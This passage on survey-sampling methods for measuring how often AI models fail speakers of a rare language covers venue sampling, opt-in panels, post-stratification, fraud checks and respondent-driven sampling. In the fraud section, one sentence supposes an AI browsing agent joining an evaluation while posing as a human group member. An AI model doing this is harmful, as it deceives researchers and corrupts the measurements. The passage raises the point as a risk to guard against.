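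Kalton and Anderson conclude that the method is worthwhile only when the group is highly concentrated in the chosen areas and a large share of its members live there. If the region held 90% of the language group, it would be best to sample it at nine times the ordinary rate, and about 7,100 interviews would give the same precision as the original 19,600. The benefit shrinks if testing a member costs much more than screening someone out. In one of their examples, the best plan halves the variance when the two costs are equal, but reduces it by only 24% when testing a member costs ten times as much. Plans also tend to rely on an old census, and the group may have moved since.

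An evaluator on a tight budget might sample only within the region. Members who live elsewhere would then have no chance of selection, and weighting could not correct for their absence. The estimate in this example would be 20%, however many people took part.

### Lists that overlap

Some groups have several partial lists but no complete one. For a survey of deaf people in Washington in the 1960s, researchers built a list from schools, social agencies, organisations for the deaf and deaf informants. According to Kalton and Anderson, the researchers included every eligible person on the list, then added an area sample of one in 120 to look for people it had missed.

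For the language group, the lists might be a cultural association's members and a newspaper's subscribers. Suppose the evaluator selects 20% of the first list and 10% of the second. Someone on both lists has an inclusion probability of 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28, and so a weight of about 3.6. The weight is 5 for someone on only the first list and 10 for someone on only the second. Without this adjustment, people on both lists would count for too much.

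Evaluators can also deal with duplicates by merging the lists beforehand, but misspelt names and different versions of an address cause errors. Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, points out that merging is unnecessary. The evaluator only needs to know whether each selected person is also on the other list, and can ask that person.

A large, cheap list can still make the estimate worse if the people who respond are unusual. For example, an evaluator might have a random sample of 196 members of a group and a list that covers half the group. The evaluator invites everyone on the list and uses the results from those who reply, instead of the random sample's, for that half. By Lohr's formula, the combined estimate has a larger expected squared error than the random sample alone once the list's results are off by more than about 3.6 percentage points. That could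 easily happen if only the keenest people on the list reply.

People who belong to no association and subscribe to no newspaper are on neither list. Adding a general sample would give them a chance of selection, but it might include almost none of them. When a complete frame costs too much, Lohr suggests limiting the conclusions to people who are on the lists. An evaluator would then report a failure rate for association members and newspaper subscribers rather than for the whole language group.

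### Sampling places and hours

If the members of a group gather in known places, an evaluator can sample the places instead of a list of people. *Design-based inference in time-location sampling* (Leon, Jauffret-Roustide and Le Strat, 2015) describes how researchers draw a random sample of venues, then of opening times at each venue, and finally of the people who arrive.

An evaluator looking for speakers of the language might draw five of 20 community centres, two of 40 half-days at each, and every third visitor. Each visit then has a 1/4 × 1/20 × 1/3 = 1/240 chance of selection, so its weight is 240. A person who comes four times during the survey period has four chances of selection, so their weight is 240 / 4 = 60. *Assessing malaria risk at night-time venues*, a survey in Namibia, used a simple version of this correction. It gave each person a weight of 1 / (f × d), where f is the sampling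 fraction at the event and d is the number of days in the past 30 on which the person had gone to that type of venue.

Ignoring how often people attend can distort the results. Suppose half of the language group visit a centre four times a month and the other half visit once. The model fails the frequent visitors 20% of the time, because they use the language more, and the others 10% of the time. Frequent visitors make up 80% of the sample, so the unweighted failure rate is 18% instead of 15%. Leon and colleagues found strong bias of this kind in simulations and considered the same problem in a French survey of drug users. Their corrected estimator remained unbiased even when people misreported how often they attended. This is useful because few people can recall every visit, and some may take the question as a check on illegal activity.

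The method needs a type of place that most of the group visits, a full list of such places, and reasonable estimates of how many people come and when. *Implementation of a sample design for a survey of program participants* (Siegfried, DeMatteis and colleagues, 2023) describes a study with nearly ideal conditions. It recruited mothers through WIC, a US nutrition programme for low-income families, which required everyone to enrol in person. The study counted only a child's first enrolment, so nobody could appear twice. It sampled 80 sites and recruited 4,367 women and infants, with a response rate of 82%, but it left out small sites, several island territories, and mothers who spoke neither English nor Spanish.

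Other groups are harder to find at venues. Gama, Martins and Dias (2017), in *HIV Research with Men Who Have Sex with Men (MSM)*, note that samples from gay bars miss men too young to enter and men from ethnic minorities who may not go to venues known as gay. Some owners forbid recruitment on their premises. A sample from community centres would also miss speakers who are housebound, live far away or avoid other speakers. These people make no visits, so dividing by the number of visits gives them no usable weight.

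Recruiting online is faster and reaches more people. Gama and colleagues cite a review in which 33 internet studies had 225,320 participants in total, while 42 time-location studies had 55,193. But the internet samples were not representative despite their size. A large European survey overrepresented younger men and men with diagnosed HIV.

### Twenty-two groups on one panel

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take part in paid studies. The company that runs it stores details such as age and nationality, so a researcher can invite only people who match the study's criteria. This makes recruitment easy, but the researcher does not know who had a chance to join the panel or why its members joined.

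*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, one of the largest AI evaluations of this kind. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through the online panel Prolific to compare 28 models. All three work for Prolific, so they have an interest in showing that its panel is useful. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three exchanges, they said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, or declared a tie.

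The study set quotas for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart, so small changes in score could move them several places. The larger shifts with age are still good evidence that a panel of mostly young people would give a misleading ranking.

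These are differences in preference, which may not match differences in failure rate, because a participant can prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Participants were also paid to think of something to discuss, and 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information. The mix of tasks could be quite different when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

### How post-stratification works

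HUMAINE recruited similar numbers from groups of very different sizes, so its raw results do not represent either country. Post-stratification corrects the make-up of a sample by reweighting it to match known population figures. Petrova and colleagues do this inside a statistical model of people's choices, in four steps:

1. Give each AI model a baseline skill, with adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnic group and politics. If one model leads another by η after these adjustments, the chance that the participant prefers it is e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν), where ν reflects how readily people declare a tie.
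2. Estimate the skills and adjustments together from all the comparisons. The adjustments move towards zero when there is little sign that groups differ.
3. Average the adjustments using each group's share of the population, taken from census data, and add the result to the baseline skill. If people aged 18 to 34 are 28% of adults, their adjustment gets 28% of the weight in the age average, however many of them took part.
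4. Use the resulting skills to predict how each model would do against the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The total is the model's score.

The method treats the three traits separately, so the adjustment for an older Asian participant is a scaled sum of the adjustments for older people, Asian people and the person's politics. If a model served older Asian users badly but served younger Asian users and other older users well, the sum would hide much of the problem.

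The strata are also broad. "Asian" in the UK covers people with many different first languages, and HUMAINE reaches only those who joined a panel and are willing to chat in English for pay. A language group that made up 1% of a stratum with 2,000 comparisons would contribute about 20 comparisons, spread over 28 models. Weighting the overall ranking to match the population does not help such a group, because a group that makes up 1% of the population gets about 1% of the influence.

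A researcher can set narrower quotas if the panel has enough people who fit them. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) used Prolific to ask 1,000 native English speakers in the US and UK how they use language technology. The first main round of 501 people included so many from the middle class that the researchers recruited another 380 only from the top and bottom of the social scale. This was worthwhile because people who placed themselves near the bottom wrote longer prompts, averaging 27 words, than those near the top, who averaged 18. But the extra recruits were still panel members, and the poorest people who lacked internet access could not take part.

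Suppose 40% of the language group's members are under 35, and the model fails them 9% of the time and older members 19% of the time. The group's true failure rate is 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 19% = 15%. If 80% of the group's members on the panel are under 35, the raw estimate is 11%. Post-stratification would weight the two age groups by 40% and 60%, which raises the estimate to 15%.

The calculation requires the age make-up of the language group, and official figures may not exist or may depend on how the question was worded, as they do for Scots. It also assumes that panel members really belong to the language group, and that those in each age band have the same failure rate as the rest of the language group in that band.

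### When most claimed members are not members

Outsiders can make up half of a screened sample even when they have nothing to gain, and payment gives them a reason to claim membership. If 100 of 10,000 people belong to the language group and 2% of the other 9,900 falsely claim to, the sample will contain 100 members and 198 outsiders, so about two-thirds of it will be outsiders. With a failure rate of 15% for members and 5% for outsiders, the measured rate will be (100 × 15% + 198 × 5%) / 298, or about 8.4%.

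For a group that makes up 20% of the population, the same share of false claims would reduce the measured rate only to 14.3%. The error is larger for a rare group because there are more non-members for every member. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the error, because the proportion of false claimants stays the same.

*Flagged for Fraud* (Hill, Hoel and colleagues, 2025) describes an online survey for American adults with ovarian cancer that received 576 responses within seven hours of being promoted on social media. Of these, 271 appeared to come from eligible people. The researchers judged 94.5% of the 271 to be fraudulent and the other 5.5% suspicious, so they had no responses they could trust.

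That survey was open to anyone with the link, whereas a panel has a record of its members. But when Bell and Gift (2023), in *Fraud in Online Surveys*, hired a well-known market research firm to survey a particular subpopulation, more than 81% of respondents seemed to have misrepresented their credentials. They found similarly high rates in panels from several of the firm's suppliers. In Bassignana and colleagues' survey, fewer than 2.5% of participants contradicted the gender, ethnicity or age in their Prolific profile. This is encouraging, but someone who lied when joining Prolific could have repeated the lie in the survey.

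Fraudulent responses can change a survey's conclusions. Willard-Grace, Klima and colleagues (2026), in *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods*, surveyed families of children with chronic illnesses in California. They classified 646 responses as valid and 905 as fraudulent. Among the valid responses, 27% reported that the child had been in hospital in the past year. Including the fraudulent responses would have raised this to 43% and lowered the share of Latino families from 55% to 28%.

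AI has made false responses harder to spot. Older bots often typed gibberish or repeated themselves, but researchers found neither problem in the written answers of the 905 fraudulent responses in California in 2023. In *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud*, Pennesi, Pellizzer and Wade (2026) cite evidence that ChatGPT's agent, which can operate a web browser, completes surveys in a way that may be difficult to distinguish from a person's. Their own 2024 study had 16 precautions in place and still received many fraudulent sign-ups. If such an agent joined an AI evaluation posing as a member of the language group, the evaluator would be measuring how well one model serves another instead of a person.

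### Checks that remove genuine members

Willard-Grace and colleagues calculated how well several common checks would have worked on their 1,551 valid and fraudulent responses.

| Check | Fraudulent responses flagged | Valid responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Took less than four minutes | 15% | 0.2% |
| Age and year of birth disagree | 22% | 2% |
| reCAPTCHA, a hidden test for bots | 52% | 0% |
| Fraud score from the survey software | 67% | 4% |
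| Either reCAPTCHA or the fraud score | 75% | 6% |
| Internet address linked to any suspicious activity | 88% | 52% |

The figures may overstate how well the checks work, because the researchers used some of the same signs to decide which responses were fraudulent. Even if the figures are right, the checks would not make the estimate for the language group accurate. Using either reCAPTCHA or the fraud score would raise the measured failure rate from 8.4% to about 11.5%, but a third of the remaining claimants would still be false. The internet address check catches more fraud but discards over half of the genuine members, so it leaves almost the same proportion of false claimants and a measured rate of about 11.6%.

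Some checks are likely to exclude the people the evaluator is looking for. Hill and colleagues list significant grammatical errors in an email as a clear warning sign, but a genuine member of a small language group may make many when writing in the majority language. Willard-Grace and colleagues stopped using picture puzzles meant to keep out bots after their technically skilled staff repeatedly failed them. A minimum or maximum completion time could also unfairly exclude someone who reads slowly or uses a screen reader.

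*Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* (McDuff, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an international survey of people with Long COVID in which the researchers kept only 798 of the 4,663 responses to the first questionnaire. Manual checks had at first removed 35 people who later appeared to be genuine. The researchers learned that one rule was too strict when real participants wrote to ask why they had not received the second questionnaire. People with less energy or confidence might not have written. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) warns that overly strict exclusions can distort findings, and cites a study in which flagged responses sometimes made the sample more diverse.

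Talking to people works better against bots and casual impostors. In one of Hill and colleagues' studies, 40 of 75 people the researchers had identified as fraudulent stopped replying after learning they would have to take a phone call. But in another study, three people pretending to be hospital staff passed the initial screening and gave whole interviews with their cameras off. The researchers caught them only when their later answers conflicted with what they had said earlier. Phone screening also excludes many deaf people and people with severely impaired speech.

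Evaluators can make fraud less attractive by not mentioning payment in advertisements and not recruiting in public social media groups, as McDuff and colleagues recommend. Recruiting through community leaders also helps, but limits the sample to people those leaders can reach. Studies that pay participants to recruit their friends need similar precautions. A screening form should not reveal which answer qualifies. Pennesi and colleagues warn that some people retake the form until they find out.

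The most direct way to check whether someone belongs to a language group is a short conversation with a native speaker. If two-thirds of the people who claim to belong do not, finding 196 genuine members means talking to about 584 people. At five minutes each, that takes 49 hours, less than a third of the time needed to screen 19,600 people from a random sample. An impostor could use an AI model to translate, but this would work least well in the languages that models handle worst. People who understand the language but hardly speak it would need another test, and the evaluator should decide beforehand whether they count as members.

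### Members who never join

Post-stratification cannot remove all the bias from a panel, even if every member is who they claim to be. It weights participants by traits such as age, ethnicity or education so that they represent others with the same recorded traits. This works only if, among people who share those traits, taking part is unrelated to how often the model fails them. Lohr calls this a strong assumption and adds that everyone must also have some chance of taking part.

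In the earlier example, weighting by age corrected the language group's failure rate from 11% to 15%. Now suppose that the older members who join panels are unusually comfortable with computers and often write in the main language. The model fails them 11% of the time, compared with 19% for older members in general. The weighted estimate is then 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 11% = 10.2%. The weighted sample matches the group's age profile, but the estimate is still almost 5 percentage points too low.

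Recording more traits can help. If the panel company asked how often people use each language, the evaluator could also weight by that, provided they had figures for the whole group. But traits that affect both joining a panel and using a chatbot, such as confidence in writing or distrust of companies, rarely appear in a census. Reweighting did not fully correct the *Literary Digest* poll either.

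An evaluator can at least calculate how much the people missing from a panel could change the failure rate. If the panel gives a failure rate of 10% and 40% of the language group would never join one, the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 6%, if the model never failed those people, to 46%, if it always did.

A small probability sample can show whether such a difference exists. The evaluator could recruit 100 members through community centres or a screened survey, give them the same test and ask whether they belong to any panel. If the model failed much more often for members outside panels than for those in them, the panel's estimate of the failure rate would be too low for the group. With only 100 people the comparison would be rough, and it would not cover members who avoid both panels and the places where the evaluator recruited.

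## Samples recruited through chains of acquaintances

Members of a group who avoid both panels and public gatherings may still answer a message from a friend. In snowball sampling, a researcher finds a few members and asks each of them to invite others, who then invite more people. The sample can grow quickly, but the participants choose whom to invite, so the researcher does not know how likely each member was to be included. People with many friends receive more invitations than isolated people, and participants tend to invite people like themselves.

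Respondent-driven sampling (RDS), introduced by Douglas Heckathorn in 1997, tries to turn a sample recruited through chains of acquaintances into an estimate for the whole group. It limits how many people each participant can invite and weights the results by how many group members each participant knows. Researchers often use it to study HIV among people who inject drugs or sell sex. *Estimating uncertainty in respondent-driven sampling using a tree bootstrap method* (Baraff, McCormick and Raftery, 2016) cites a count of more than 460 RDS studies in 69 countries by 2015.

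### Coupons and two rewards

An RDS study starts with a few seeds, who are members of the group chosen by the researcher. The UK's Office for National Statistics tried the method on smartphones and published the results in *Testing smartphone-based respondent-driven sampling* (August 2026). Its procedure had four steps:

1. A seed completes the survey and receives a £10 voucher by text message.
2. The seed also receives a few invitation codes, typically two or three, to pass on to other members of the group. Face-to-face studies use paper coupons instead.
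3. Anyone who uses a code completes the survey, then receives £10 and codes of their own. The person who invited them receives £5.
4. The seeds' recruits form the first wave, the people they recruit form the second, and so on until the sample is large enough.

The limit on codes prevents a few popular people from filling the sample with their friends. It also makes the chains longer, so later waves depend less on who the seeds were. Because each code is unique, the researchers can see who recruited whom without asking anyone to name their friends.

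The evaluator must also ask participants how many members of the group they know, which gives each participant's network size. In a trial in York, where the group was everyone living in the city, participants reported how many friends, acquaintances and relatives in the city they had talked to in the past three days. In the running case, the evaluator could ask how many speakers of the language each participant had talked to or messaged in the past week.

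### Weighting by network size

The most common RDS estimate, RDS-II, treats recruitment as a random walk through the group's social network, in which each participant picks the next at random from all the members they know. Gile and Handcock (2018) explain in *Respondent-Driven Sampling* that after many steps, the chance that the walk is at a given person is proportional to the number of members that person knows.

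To see why, suppose the chances already follow this pattern, so someone with 20 contacts has 20 shares of probability and someone with 4 has 4. At the next step, each person's shares divide equally among their contacts, so each person gives one share to each contact. The person with 20 contacts therefore receives 20 shares, the person with 4 receives 4, and the pattern repeats. If the network connects every member to every other, directly or through other people, the chances settle into this pattern over a long enough walk, whoever the seed was.

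Someone with 20 contacts is therefore five times as likely to enter the sample as someone with 4. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving each participant a weight of one divided by their network size:

F = Σ(yᵢ/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is participant i's network size, and yᵢ is 1 if the model failed for them and 0 if it did not. If each participant tries several tasks, yᵢ is the share of those tasks on which the model failed.

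Suppose six members of the language group take part. The model fails one of the four who know 20 other members, and both of the two who know only 4. The unweighted failure rate is 3/6, or 50%, but RDS-II gives

(1/20 + 2/4) / (4/20 + 2/4) = 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 79%

The estimate depends heavily on the answers of people who know few others. If the two people with 4 contacts had each reported 10, the estimate would have been 62.5%. Some reports of network size are wrong. *Implementation of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Bertoni, Szklo and Bastos, 2026) surveyed e-cigarette users in Rio de Janeiro. About 6% of participants gave impossible answers, such as saying they knew fewer users than the recruitment records linked them to. The researchers replaced these answers, partly because a very small reported network would have given a participant a very large weight.

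### What the other estimators add

An older estimate, RDS-I, also uses the record of who recruited whom. If acquaintance is mutual, the group the model fails has as many ties to the group it serves well as the second group has to the first. Suppose 68% of the people recruited by someone the model failed had no failure, and 12% of those recruited by someone it served well had one. If people in both groups know equally many others on average, the estimated failure rate is 12 / (12 + 68) = 15%. If the people the model failed know half as many others, the 68 is halved and the estimate rises to 12 / (12 + 34) = 26%.

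This calculation corrects for differences in how many people each kind of participant recruits. *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (Goel and Salganik, 2010) mentions a study of New York jazz musicians in which women recruited over 60% more participants than men. RDS-II does not make this correction, but its variance is lower.

Both estimates assume that the same person could enter the sample more than once. Real studies don't allow this, which matters when the sample includes much of the group. If the six people in the earlier example were the whole language group, the true failure rate would be 50%, not the 79% that RDS-II gives. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (Gile, 2010) proposed a successive-sampling estimator, which simulates drawing people one at a time without putting them back and uses the results to estimate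 each person's inclusion probability. It gives the same answer as RDS-II for a very large group and the plain average when everyone takes part. But it requires the size of the group, which researchers often don't know.

Lu's estimator drops the assumption that people choose recruits at random. It uses participants' reports about the make-up of their networks, such as how many of their contacts are women, and so can correct for a tendency to recruit women more often than their share of those contacts would predict. The extra questions make the survey longer, and the correction works only for traits that people can report about their friends, such as gender. Few people know how often a chatbot fails each of their friends, so Lu's estimator may improve the estimated mix of men and women while leaving a bias in the failure rate itself.

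### Trials in York, among Travellers and on boats

The British trials show how much the choice of estimator can matter. The York trial's estimates of the city's make-up could be checked directly against the 2021 census. An interviewer recruited six seeds in a public place, and four of them started chains of between 66 and 337 people. The trial collected 807 usable responses in about five weeks. Very few people over 64 took part, so the Office for National Statistics compared only the younger age groups with the census, using the successive-sampling estimator.

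| Age | RDS estimate | 95% interval | Census | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 15.1% | 10.9–19.3% | 25.3% | −10.2 |
| 25–34 | 35.0% | 29.4–40.6% | 19.4% | +15.6 |
| 35–44 | 30.0% | 24.4–35.6% | 18.3% | +11.7 |
| 45–54 | 10.5% | 7.3–13.7% | 18.9% | −8.4 |
| 55–64 | 9.4% | 6.0–12.9% | 18.2% | −8.8 |

None of the age intervals contained the census value. The interval for the share of women, 51.3% to 60.9%, barely contained the census value of 51.6%.

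Participants probably did not choose recruits at random. Men and women reported similar proportions of their own sex among their contacts, but both mostly recruited women. Black residents make up 1% of the city's population but were 3.5% of the people whom non-Black participants recruited.

Errors in a sample's age mix could bias the estimated failure rate. Suppose the language group has the same age mix as York, and the model fails 25% of the time for members aged 45 to 64 and 9% of the time for younger ones. The true failure rate would be about 15%, but an RDS sample with York's errors would give about 12%. Post-stratification could correct this particular error if reliable age figures existed for the group.

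The second trial recruited people who identify as Gypsy, Roma or Traveller, with help from two support organisations. Two seeds started chains of 115 and 97 people, while four others recruited no more than three people each. After exclusions, 222 responses remained. RDS-I estimated the share of women at 35.8%, with an interval from 24.5% to 47%, and RDS-II estimated it at 36.9%. Lu's estimator gave 47.4%, much closer to the census figure of 50.6%.

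This result is encouraging, but it covers only one trait in one trial, and the statisticians published no interval for Lu's estimate. They also compared the age estimates with the census, but the census may miss members of these communities. The share of women is a better test because it should be about half, regardless of whom the census missed.

The third trial, of people who live on boats, received only 35 valid responses. Five of its 12 seeds recruited nobody, and the most productive chain had 10 people. The trial took place in March, and a support worker later explained that boat dwellers meet much more often in warm weather. The statisticians thought smartphone recruitment was promising, but concluded that estimators assuming random recruitment were "too inaccurate for real-world use".

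### Why recruitment is not random

*Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling*, by McCreesh, Frost and colleagues, shows in more detail how such biases arise. It reports an RDS survey in a rural Ugandan population that researchers already interviewed every year. The survey targeted the population's 2,402 male heads of household, and 927 took part. The sample was representative in most respects but included too few younger men and richer men. Neither RDS-I nor RDS-II corrected the shortage.

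To find out why, McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013), in *Respondent Driven Sampling*, asked recruiters whom they had offered coupons to. The recruiters reported offering them to 33% of men aged 50 or over, but to only 18% of those in their twenties and one of the 47 under 20. Neighbours may not have regarded unmarried young men as heads of household. Of the men offered coupons, 69% in the highest of four socioeconomic groups took part, compared with 85% in the lowest, perhaps because the reward was soap, salt or school notebooks worth about a dollar.

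McCreesh, Copas and colleagues then gave extra weight to the kinds of men who were less likely to turn up after receiving a coupon. This reduced the typical error in the socioeconomic estimates by 38%, but in the age estimates by only 2%. The weights could not correct for men who never received a coupon.

An evaluator could also ask recruiters about the friends who declined. Recruiters could usually give a friend's age, but not say how well AI models work for that friend. Yet people who have given up on chatbots may be the most likely both to decline an invitation to test one and to experience failures.

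Participants may also choose which friends to recruit based on the study's topic. Goel and Salganik cite a Brazilian study in which men tended to recruit friends who they thought took more sexual risks and would benefit from an HIV test. Participants in an AI evaluation might similarly think first of friends who complain about the model. If they were twice as likely to invite a friend the model fails as any other friend, a true failure rate of 15% would look like 26%. Neither RDS-I nor RDS-II would correct this bias.

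Researchers can make the random choice themselves if participants give them a list of contacts. Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, tried this with garment workers in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic. They paid workers a small amount for each colleague's phone number they shared from their recent calls. In one arm, the researchers drew recruits from these lists at random. In the other, which imitated ordinary respondent-driven sampling, they invited the contacts participants felt most comfortable referring.

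Visokay and colleagues compared the results with a 2017 survey of 1,500 workers. With traditional RDS intervals, ordinary recruitment matched the earlier survey on none of six traits, and random recruitment matched it on one. With a newer kind of interval, ordinary recruitment matched it on four traits and random recruitment on five. Under this newer method, random recruitment reduced the overall error by about a fifth. Six traits are too few to measure the advantage precisely, and the workforce may have changed since 2017.

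An evaluator could use this design for a language group whose members face little stigma. Even then, some people will refuse to share their contacts. Among the Bangladeshi workers who spoke to colleagues by phone, 30% of men and 37% of women refused.

### Chains that stay in one circle

Even if participants choose which friends to recruit at random, the sample can be unrepresentative when chains are short and friends are alike. Suppose the language group is split equally between two districts. The model fails members in the first district 25% of the time and those in the second 5% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 15%. Participants all know the same number of people and recruit someone from their own district nine times out of ten.

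If every seed comes from the first district, 90% of the first wave will too. That share will fall to 66% by the fifth wave and 55% by the tenth. The failure rate within each wave will fall slowly, from 23% in the first to 18% in the fifth and 16% in the tenth. Adjusting for network size won't correct this, because everyone in the example has the same number of contacts.

Gile and Handcock found the same problem in simulations of 1,000 people, of whom half took part. When all the seeds had the same infection status, shorter chains gave more biased estimates. Stronger clustering by infection status also increased the variance of the estimates, by a factor of 3.5 even when the seeds were balanced. Leaving the early waves out of the calculation did not reliably remove the bias and could add some. An evaluator should therefore start with a few varied seeds and leave enough time for long chains.

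When each participant recruits more people, the sample grows faster but can fill up with people from the same circle. *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (2015) derives a limit on how many people each participant should recruit. In the two-district example, the excess of people from the seeds' district shrinks to 0.8 of its previous size with every wave, so the limit is 1/0.8², or about 1.6 recruits per participant. Above this limit, the design effect keeps growing with the sample. If each participant recruited two others, quadrupling an already large sample would reduce the margin of error by only about 36%, compared with 50% for a simple random sample.

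Some networks are too fragmented for recruitment chains to work. Visokay and colleagues could analyse only the men in their study because the women's network had too few connections. A speaker of a small language who knows no other speakers cannot be invited through a chain. If the group is split into communities that never mix, an evaluator needs seeds in each one, and RDS has no principled way to combine the results from different communities.

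### Four hundred people who count as forty

Even if every assumption holds, an RDS estimate can be far less precise than expected for its sample size. Goel and Salganik tested the method on 85 networks that earlier researchers had mapped. One consisted of 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, including sex workers and people who injected drugs, and the others were friendship networks in American schools. They simulated 10,000 RDS surveys of 500 people on each network. The simulated participants always chose recruits at random, took part when invited and reported their network size correctly.

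The estimates had almost no bias, but their variance was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample. The median design effect was 5.9 in the schools and 11.0 in Colorado Springs, where it reached 58.3 for one trait. In a review of 91 RDS studies that Goel and Salganik cite, more than half had planned for a design effect below 1.5, and none had planned for 2.5 or more.

With a design effect of 10, 400 members of the language group provide as much information as 40 independent ones. If the model fails 15% of them, the Wilson interval runs from about 7% to 29%, whereas the textbook margin of error for 400 independent people would be only 3.5 points. The interval still excludes the 5% failure rate for other users, so the evaluator could conclude that the model serves the language group worse. Measuring the rate to within 5 points would take 1,960 recruits, compared with 196 if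 they were independent.

These design effects may be too high for tests of AI models. They apply to lasting traits, such as being unemployed, whereas a single failure also depends on chance and on the particular request. Friends do not usually share that part of the variation. If the correlation between two results from the same person is 0.3, lasting differences between people account for 30% of the variance. A design effect of 10 for that part and 1 for the rest gives an overall design effect of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 = 3.7, so 400 people who did one task each would be equivalent to a simple random sample of about 108. Unequal weights or friends bringing similar tasks would reduce this number further. Without measurements from real AI tests, a cautious evaluator should plan for a design effect near 10.

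Weighting by network size does not solve the variance problem either. In Goel and Salganik's simulations, weighted and unweighted estimates had similar overall errors for most traits, because those traits were only weakly related to how many people someone knew. Weighting reduced the error much more for unemployment, drug dealing and sex work, which were more closely related to network size.

One real RDS survey sampled the students of a large American university, whose traits were already known. According to Goel and Salganik, its estimates were generally within five percentage points of the true values. But most of the traits were each shared by fewer than 10% of students, so errors of that size were large relative to the true values. A survey with errors of up to five points could report a true failure rate of 15% as anything from 10% to 20%.

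### Intervals that are too narrow

In Goel and Salganik's simulations, the standard 95% intervals typically contained the true value only 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools. An evaluator might accept a noisy estimate if its interval showed how noisy it was, but someone who ran a single survey would have had no obvious way of knowing that the interval was too narrow.

Verdery, Mouw and colleagues (2015), in *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling*, traced the problem to the usual methods of calculating variance, which assume that a recruit's result depends on the recruiter's result but not on the results of people earlier in the chain. That assumption fails if, for example, a branch of the chain comes from one village where people write in a strong dialect, because a villager whom the model serves well still tends to recruit neighbours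 whom it serves badly.

The assumption was wrong for every trait that Verdery and colleagues could test in 215 school and university networks. In the school networks, a common formula estimated the variance at only about 15% of its true value, which makes a confidence interval about 40% as wide as it should be. Researchers with a single sample would often have missed the problem, because in simulated samples of 200 people, a test of the assumption failed to detect the violation between 36% and 79% of the time, depending on the trait.

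The newer intervals in the Bangladeshi study come from the tree bootstrap, which Baraff and colleagues developed. A computer draws at random from the original seeds, allowing repeats, then draws from each chosen seed's recruits in the same way, and so on down the chains. Some branches appear several times and others disappear. Repeating this many times shows how much the estimate depends on which branches happened to be recruited.

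In simulations on the Colorado Springs network, the tree bootstrap's 95% intervals came much closer to the right coverage than those of older methods, whose coverage rarely exceeded 70%. Green, McCormick and Raftery (2020) justified the tree bootstrap mathematically for regular recruitment trees in *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling*. Real trees are irregular, and resampling cannot add people whom nobody invited. An evaluator should use the tree bootstrap, but its wider interval can still surround a biased estimate.

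### From a survey to a test of a model

An evaluator could use RDS to test an AI model by replacing the survey with a session in which participants bring their own requests, such as a letter they need to write, and use the model in the language they normally choose. A native speaker would judge the answers against the stated standard, and the evaluator would record each participant's network size and recruiter. If the requests resemble the ones members normally make, RDS-II would then estimate the average failure rate over members, which is the figure needed in the running case.

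A search found no AI evaluations that used RDS estimators, but some AI studies recruit through less formal chains. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of people's experiences with speech recognition in four American communities, recruited 61 of its 215 participants by word of mouth on the Gulf Coast. An AI study in Nigeria, discussed in the later section on simulated users, used snowball sampling. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of recruitment for participatory AI projects, describes researchers who reach marginalised communities through their own earlier contacts, local organisers or partner institutions. These methods can find people and build trust, but they do not by themselves provide inclusion probabilities.

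Cost is one drawback of RDS. At £10 for taking part and £5 for each successful invitation, 1,960 recruits would cost about £29,000 in rewards alone. If the group is rare but willing to answer a survey, screening 19,600 people for half a minute each could well be cheaper and would give known inclusion probabilities. RDS makes more sense when no usable sampling frame exists or when members would not admit their membership to a stranger.

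Before choosing respondent-driven sampling (RDS), the evaluator should find out whether members of the group know one another and would pass on an invitation. Leonard reviewed 39 RDS studies of ethnic minorities and recommends doing this research before recruitment starts, and using translated materials or bilingual interviewers.

### Payment and fraud

Even with preparation, chains can stop early. In *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling*, Thunnissen, Buffel and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit 625 men who have sex with men in Belgium, but only 193 took part. They used all 38 seeds they could find, and the longest chain reached seven waves. Community representatives said these men already received too many research requests and considered it bad manners to share survey links. Payments of €10 for taking part and €5 for each recruit did not overcome this reluctance.

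Higher payments can help recruitment. In Rio de Janeiro, Bertoni and colleagues raised both rewards from just under $2 to just under $4 after seeds said the original amount was too low. Recruitment then improved, and the survey reached 330 participants in chains of up to 21 waves. But across studies, Leonard found no clear relationship between payment size and successful recruitment. In one of those studies, helping friends earn money motivated participants more than their own recruitment reward did.

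Paying only for successful invitations also affects who takes part, because it encourages participants to choose friends who are likely to accept and may lead them to pressure reluctant ones. Visokay and colleagues avoided this incentive by paying for each phone number, whether or not the person later took part. This gave participants a reason to invent contacts, but only 4.7% of answered calls reached someone who did not know the person named on the list.

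RDS studies attract some of the same false claims as opt-in panels, and a false participant can recruit more false participants. In the Gypsy, Roma and Traveller trial, 44 responses appeared to come from one person using several SIM cards or virtual phone numbers. The researchers noticed that the numbers in one chain were almost consecutive. In Rio, 156 of 508 attempts to enter the survey were ineligible or duplicates. Bertoni and colleagues looked for similar email addresses and for recruits who gave the recruiter's date of birth, which suggested that someone had invited themselves.

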